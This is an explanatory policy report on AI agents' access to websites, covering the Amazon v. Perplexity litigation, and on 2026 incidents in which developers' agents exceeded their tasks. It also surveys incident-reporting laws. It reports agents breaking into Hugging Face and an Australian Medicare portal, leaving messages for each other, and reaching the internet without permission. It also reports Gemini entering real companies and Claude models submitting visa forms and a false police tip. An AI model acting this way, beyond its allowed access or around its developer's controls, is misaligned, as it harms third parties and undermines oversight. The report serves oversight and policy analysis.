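A website's owner can refuse agents in several ways, the mildest of which is a robots.txt file. Under the published standard for the file, its rules are not a form of access authorisation, so they work only if visitors comply. Few developers in the AI Agent Index have promised that their crawlers will.

Even those promises may not cover the Lisbon agent. A crawler collects pages in bulk, for a search engine or for training a model, while the Lisbon agent opens one page because a person asked it to. Perplexity, which makes AI search and browsing tools, has told website owners that fetches requested by a user generally ignore robots.txt for this reason. The reasoning is plausible for a single page but less convincing when millions of users send agents to the same small guesthouse's site, since the server has to handle the traffic whoever asked for it.

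An owner can also forbid agents in its terms of use, block them technically or go to court. Amazon has done all three. Its case against Perplexity is the leading test so far of whether a user's permission is enough to give an agent access.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the pages on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. The Assistant entered anyway, and its web requests lacked the label that would have identified it as an agent and allowed Amazon to block it.

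Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform could shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. On 9 March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the trial court found that Amazon was likely to win whether or not its customers had permitted the Assistant to use their accounts.

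The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, concentrated on who had entered Amazon's computers. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasons in these steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither.
2. To "access" a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer and never contact Amazon's directly.
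3. The user therefore enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool.
4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might be guilty of helping Perplexity to break in.

*Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the court in that case had assumed, without discussing it, that the defendant had gained access.

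The ruling is narrow. Smith writes that it creates no new legal regime for agents, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as entering. A court could easily decide the second step differently for another product, because some agents operate a browser on the developer's own servers, so the developer's computer does contact the website. The decision may not protect a travel company that runs its agent this way.

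Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted.

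The Ninth Circuit had pointed to that route in a footnote, which says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the user is the one accessing Amazon's store, the user also breaks those terms by using an agent. Amazon could then close the customer's account without suing anyone. To win a claim against Perplexity over the terms, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted them itself or wrongly caused customers to break them.

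Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's agent, the evening before it filed the new complaint. Muse users saw a message stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

### The user's choice and the owner's refusal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, argues that the ruling is right legally and technically because users operate the tool. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. On this view, a shop that lets customers in should not choose the software they use. The Ninth Circuit partly agreed, and wrote that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

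Amazon replies that the Assistant, unlike Safari, acts on its own. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps which buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which need the restaurant's agreement, and to online travel agencies, which need the airline's. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details because they are kept in secure storage.

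The comparison with delivery apps is only partly convincing. A delivery app lists restaurants on its own platform and deals with diners directly, whereas the Assistant works inside the customer's existing Amazon account. But a company whose agent shops for millions of people influences what they see and buy, as a delivery app does, and the shop has to deal with the complaints.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also thin. It argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the court considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. An owner's case is much stronger when agents cause losses it can measure, such as when they reserve rooms at a Lisbon guesthouse and cancel them on the last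 evening.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would be a reasonable middle position. The guesthouse could then accept agents that book one room and refuse those that hold five rooms. But identification also makes it easy for a dominant shop to exclude every agent except its own, which competition law would have to address. The travel company can avoid most of the uncertainty by seeking agreements with the airlines and hotels it uses most, and having its agent hand the booking back to the traveller when a site refuses the agent.

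## How agent failures in 2026 came to light

Amazon knew that Perplexity's agent was in its store. During 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also entered or used other organisations' systems without permission, and most of those organisations did not know an agent was involved until someone told them. Their wait depended on the detection delay, which is the time from the event until the developer notices what its agent did, and the notice delay, which is the time from then until the developer tells the organisation affected.

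### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, including a research model it did not plan to release. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the open internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private code repositories.

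Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. OpenAI's investigators saw no connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

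Other sources date the attack slightly differently. Fortune (2026), relying on Hugging Face's report, says it began on 9 July. Tom's Hardware counts ten days before Hugging Face learned who was responsible, while OpenAI's dates give nine. The Security Affairs article *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that was harsher on OpenAI. According to Reuters, the company noticed nothing for over a week, by which time Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it.

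OpenAI's first announcement also left out a lot. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. The report came out in August, and it includes some dates that do not reflect well on OpenAI:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
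- On 27 June, an alert led staff to one of the hacking evaluations. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI took a compromised service offline. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The nine-day detection delay therefore understates the problem, because it is counted from the break-in and leaves out six weeks of warnings. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning, tools and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Closer monitoring should help, but staff had an alert in June and still let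 the evaluation continue.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked another internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

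OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws.

The news then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles press reports. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare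 Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he questioned the company's delay.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and for its response. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the response had not been "good enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Australia now plans an AI safety regulator.

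*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) criticises OpenAI for waiting a month to report and for using a general public inbox. The first criticism seems right, since a two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia start fixing the flaw. The inbox is easier to defend because it exists to receive reports of security flaws. But a phone call was also justified, because OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited a flaw, while most people who write to the inbox have only found one.

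### Google's Gemini and three companies

In May, a security testing firm called Irregular gave Google's Gemini model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. Irregular had mistakenly given the company a name that matched a real internet domain and left internet access on in some of its test environments. In three runs, Gemini got into the systems of real companies. It stopped when it identified the systems as real. Sabin (2026) reported the incident in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

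Irregular says that in late July it notified the AI laboratories involved. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal learned of them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew, but she did not say when. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google also said that there had been no damage and that it did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, which is when a model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

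Google's explanation has some merit. Gemini had instructions to break into a company of that name and acted as if it were doing so, whereas OpenAI's agents in July bypassed restrictions they had run into. But the explanation does not account for Google's silence, because a company needs to know about a break-in regardless of the agent's intent. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticizes Google for keeping the incidents quiet for months, and Fischer and Presta put the delay at nearly two months from when Google learned of them.

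Responsibility for the tests was also unclear. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had a different understanding of how the tests would run. The travel company and its AI laboratory could have the same problem if each assumes the other has blocked payments during a trial.

### Anthropic's visa applications and false tip

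Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that tests of this kind produced 20 incomplete visa applications. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one to May and 19 to August. The State Department had processed none of them when the tests came to light, and said the applications had not compromised its systems. The gap between May and August suggests that Anthropic either missed the first application or did not fix the cause.

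In another test, on 18 July, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Viviani's *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the police both publicly confirmed the episode.

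Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting a false homicide tip sent by an Anthropic AI. The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. That was partly luck, because a more detailed description could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

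Anthropic published both cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It had already briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. It has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House responded by demanding that developers disclose such incidents immediately.

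Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds, but without the names, outsiders can check whether "minimal" is accurate only if an affected organisation speaks up, as the Philadelphia police did.

### Which delay was longer

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case. Where a company gave only an approximate date, or none, the table shows the delay as a range or an upper limit.

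| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Detection delay | Notice delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | By 18 September | 7 to 13 weeks | Up to about 8 weeks |
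| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | Up to 5 months for the first | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | About 10 weeks | Probably 1 to 2 weeks |

The detection delay was longer for Hugging Face, Medicare and Philadelphia, and probably for Gemini too, if Google first heard of the break-ins from Irregular. The visa applications case has too few dates to tell.

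If the alert on 19 July counts as OpenAI noticing the Hugging Face break-in, the delays become eight days and one day. The total in the Medicare case is 83 days in both American and Australian time. Press reports often give 84 because they mix an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. Neither difference changes which delay was longer.

A reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers an event, so it can shorten only the delay between discovery and notice. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within three days of discovery, the agency would have heard after about 57 days instead of 83. The same limit would have cut perhaps a week or two from the roughly eleven-week delay for the Philadelphia police, and would have saved Hugging Face no time. To shorten the detection delay, developers have to monitor agents while they run, or at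 least search the records soon afterwards.

Deadlines for developers also don't prevent delays by the organisations they notify. Services Australia took twelve days from the email to ask OpenAI a question, longer than OpenAI took to identify its agents as the intruder at Hugging Face.

Prompt disclosure by one company can still help others detect failures sooner, because it leads them to check their own records. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its test records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real companies during Irregular's tests, and told Irregular and the companies on 27 July. Irregular notified the laboratories at about the same time, so Google probably learned about Gemini from Irregular. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own search after the same incident. Quite possibly, none of these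 cases would be public if Hugging Face had kept quiet about its intruder.

A missed incident leaves its cause in place. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January, in a test built by the same partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes all four to a misconfiguration that connected its models to the open internet. Irregular says Gemini's break-ins involved the same security issues. Irregular could have fixed its tests before Gemini took them in May if someone had noticed the January incident within a few weeks and told the company.

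### What the cases share and where they differ

All five cases happened while a developer or its contractor was training or testing a model, not while a customer was using one. No outsider directed any of the agents, through prompt injection or otherwise. Each agent had an ordinary assignment from its developer. It went beyond that assignment while trying to finish it, as the Lisbon agent does when it emails forty attendees to ask for a spare room.

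OpenAI's and Google's agents broke into systems, whereas Anthropic's models used public web forms. Security teams look for intruders, so they had some chance of catching OpenAI's agents, but a false tip sent through a form looks like any other tip until a detective follows it up.

The harm ranged from a serious intrusion at Hugging Face, where agents took private code and data, to visa applications that nobody processed. The agent in the Medicare case took non-public statistics but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no personal information. Google reported no damage, though the three companies Gemini entered have not given their own accounts.

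Each incident became public in a different way. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible. A prime minister revealed the Medicare breach, and journalists uncovered the Gemini incidents. Anthropic was the only developer to publish its own cases before someone outside the company exposed them, and it did so after other developers' incidents had been in the news for two months.

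### What remains unknown

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through disclosures by independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached and government evaluators. US law did not clearly require anyone to report any of the break-ins, so developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish.

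Affected organisations do not reliably notice agent failures. None of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed the break-in before Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company whose intruder took thousands of actions over several days. A guesthouse in Lisbon would be much less likely to spot one false booking.

The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. Anthropic's search in July covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic came across in August only because it was assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic found the fourth break-in in those transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude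 to review, and Claude found no other case as severe.

That result is reassuring about severe incidents, although the reviewer was a Claude model and may share blind spots with the models it reviewed. A month later, Anthropic published the visa applications and the false tip, which it considered less severe. A company that searches this widely and publishes minor cases will appear to have more failures than one that does neither. Before September, Google was one of the few large laboratories with no publicly known break-in, but it turned out that Google had not disclosed any.

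Every case here came from testing, probably partly because test records are easier to search. A laboratory has the full transcripts of its own tests, but Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that a customer's agent makes. If the Lisbon agent sent a false report to the police, the record would be in the travel company's trace, which the company might have no reason to read. The cases are therefore weak evidence of whether agents go wrong more often in testing or in ordinary use.

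The disclosures also reveal little about how often agents fail, because almost none include the number of comparable runs that went well. One exception is an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. However, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. Nobody has published the rate for a travel agent with a €900 budget, but it is presumably far lower.

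## Which failures must be reported, to whom and how fast

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia. A law would forbid such a wait only if it covered the company and required it to report that kind of event. California and the EU already require the largest developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws clearly covers the Medicare breach.

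### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the duty to report on any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

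1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

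A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

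The first three events require someone to have been harmed, and the second seems to require harm on a huge scale. Only the fourth can cover a failure before it causes harm, and it requires deception. It would not cover an agent that openly ignored a restriction, however dangerous the result might have been.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four events and computing threshold as California's law. They differ from it mainly in their deadlines, recipients and penalties.

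| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Mostly from January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
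| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July. Its audit requirements start later than most of the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

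Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour window considerably shorter than California's. What starts the window may matter as much as its length. A developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating, which is roughly the reason OpenAI gave for its delay in Australia. That argument would be much weaker in New York or Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred starts the window. All three states accept amended reports, so a developer can file early and correct the details later.

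The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

None of these laws requires the developer to notify an organisation harmed by its agent. Suppose the Medicare breach had qualified as a critical safety incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, so the report would have been due in California by 27 August, or by 15 August under a 72-hour rule. But the report would have gone to an American state office, so Services Australia might still have heard nothing until 10 September unless an official passed the news on.

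The public would probably not have heard either. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain California's incident reports through public records requests, and that companies' trade secrets may be redacted even from legislators' copies. New York and Illinois also keep the reports confidential. Any member of the public, such as a guesthouse owner, can still report a critical safety incident they suspect a frontier model caused to any of the three states. The authorities must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

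### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two reporting duties, one for models and one for high-risk systems. Both use the term "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
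- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a much lower threshold than California's. For example, an agent that destroyed one factory could trigger a report in Europe, while California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. These developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, sets no deadline in days. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

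The general-purpose AI code of practice supplies the numbers. The code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have, agree to send a first report within these limits after learning that their model was involved:

| Event | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
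| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a five-day limit would have run out on 25 July. The compliance website RiskTemplate (2026) lists the maximum fine for general-purpose model providers as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, about three weeks after the break-in.

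The European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as an agent sold for screening job applicants. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. Member states set the penalties for failing to report.

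If a recruiting agent rejects every applicant over 50 and this breaches EU equality law, the provider has up to 15 days to report it, even though nobody was physically harmed or lost property. If the agent did this in several countries, the limit could fall to two days. In some cases the period starts when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the provider could lose most of its time before anyone tells it. The Act separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately.

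Article 73 probably applies to few systems for now, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* dates the Commission's draft guidance on the article to 26 September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline for issuing guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system as the first aim of reporting. But a provider has to report only after a serious incident has happened, so the warning can help prevent only later incidents.

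### The federal definitions

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists older rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to tell people when a breach has exposed their personal information. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

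The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will create a wider federal duty to report cyber incidents, but the rule that would put it into effect was still waiting for White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report attacks on their own systems. A developer whose agent broke into one of those systems would have no duty under the rule unless the developer also ran critical infrastructure.

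The October practices by NIST, NSA and CISA start from the developer's side and define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, as long as they set the limits of the task or preserve humans' ability to oversee the agent. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. If the Lisbon agent found a way to switch off its own spending limit, that could count even if it never bought anything.

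"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies therefore treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. They don't justify the distinction at length, but it makes sense because the remedies differ. After an injection, the company has to find the attacker's text and protect the agent from similar attacks. If nobody directed the agent, the company has to find out why it exceeded its limits.

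The distinction is harder to apply on the day a company discovers a failure. Suppose the Lisbon agent emails forty conference attendees to ask for a spare room. The emails may be a control incident if the agent did this unprompted, but not if hidden text on a hotel's web page told it to. The emails look the same either way, so the travel company may need to read the whole trace to find out which happened. A reporting law that copied the definition should probably require a report before the company knows the cause. Otherwise, a company could delay by saying it was still looking for a prompt injection.

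Gemini's break-ins fit the definition, even though Google could argue that the operator had instructed them because the exercise named the company to hack. Irregular meant the exercise to stay within a fictional company, and the definition covers implicit limits on a task.

The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the AI system's role. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or information, while a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A thief who steals the password to the traveller's inbox causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment with a card it legitimately holds may cause only a control incident.

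A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, it would be a near miss if a tester noticed that an agent could switch off its spending limit and fixed the flaw before the agent did so.

The definition is less clear about how serious an action must be. It requires "significant" actions, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. NSA (2026) words its press release somewhat differently, describing a control incident as having "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, an agent disabling a monitor inside its own laboratory might not count, although the formal definition appears to include it.

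The practices end with three steps for reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Coordinating with affected parties would have been the most useful step for Services Australia, because no reporting law described above requires it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes notifying the government from sharing information. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event, whereas sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

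The practices are voluntary, though NSA urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

### The White House demand and the bills in Congress

The White House AI task force's October demand for immediate disclosure of incidents does not appear to have the force of law, although Axios reporters Curi, Caputo and Fried described it as a mandate. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their limits. A developer that ignored the task force would still risk its relations with the administration, and that risk may worry it more than a $1 million fine.

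Congress could supply one. In September, Merken and Scarcella described a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a duty of care, which would require developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Congress had passed neither by early December. If a federal reporting duty becomes law, all three states could let developers follow it instead of the state rule, provided it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still want copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

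### Three cases under each definition

The state definition misses all three of the cases in this table, and the federal one covers at least two of them.

| Case | State "critical safety incident" | EU "serious incident" | Federal "control incident" | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Officials in California said no | Disputed | Yes | Yes, with Hugging Face as the target |
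| OpenAI and Medicare | No known injury or deception | Doubtful, since no patient records seem to have leaked | Yes | Yes, with Services Australia as the target |
| Anthropic's visa applications | No | Almost certainly not | Depends on whether they were "significant" | Probably not, because the form was public |

The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to the state definition. The conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and evading the developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and no one has reported losses close to $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not have applied. Regulators would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic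 risk. GovAI notes that California's officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but they say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all. The agents took private code and data, which does not obviously amount to serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding. It may also matter that the Act mainly governs models that developers put on the EU market, since one of the two models in the test was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

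The investigation could settle some of these questions. If the AI Office concludes that a cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report, developers will have a much wider reporting duty in Europe than in any American state. If OpenAI successfully argues that its report was voluntary, the next developer may decide not to report.

California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A developer can therefore be sued over an incident it had no duty to report, but the state could hardly have sued if Hugging Face had not already announced the break-in.

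The visa applications are the hardest case to classify under the federal definition. The agencies list unauthorised communications with outside parties among their examples of control incidents, and sending forms to the State Department fits. Whether 20 incomplete applications that nobody processed are "significant" is a matter of judgement. If they are not, they look like near misses, because a model that submits real forms without permission could easily submit one that somebody acts on.

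### Who falls outside

The travel company that runs the Lisbon agent has no duty under the three state laws, because it has not trained a frontier model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. New York also exempts in-state universities for their academic research on AI.

Developers of smaller models are also not covered, including many who publish open models that anyone can download. A company that releases an open model above the threshold is covered, but it may never learn of an incident, because it receives no requests and keeps no records when people run the model on their own computers. A duty that starts when the developer discovers an incident would therefore rarely take effect for such models.

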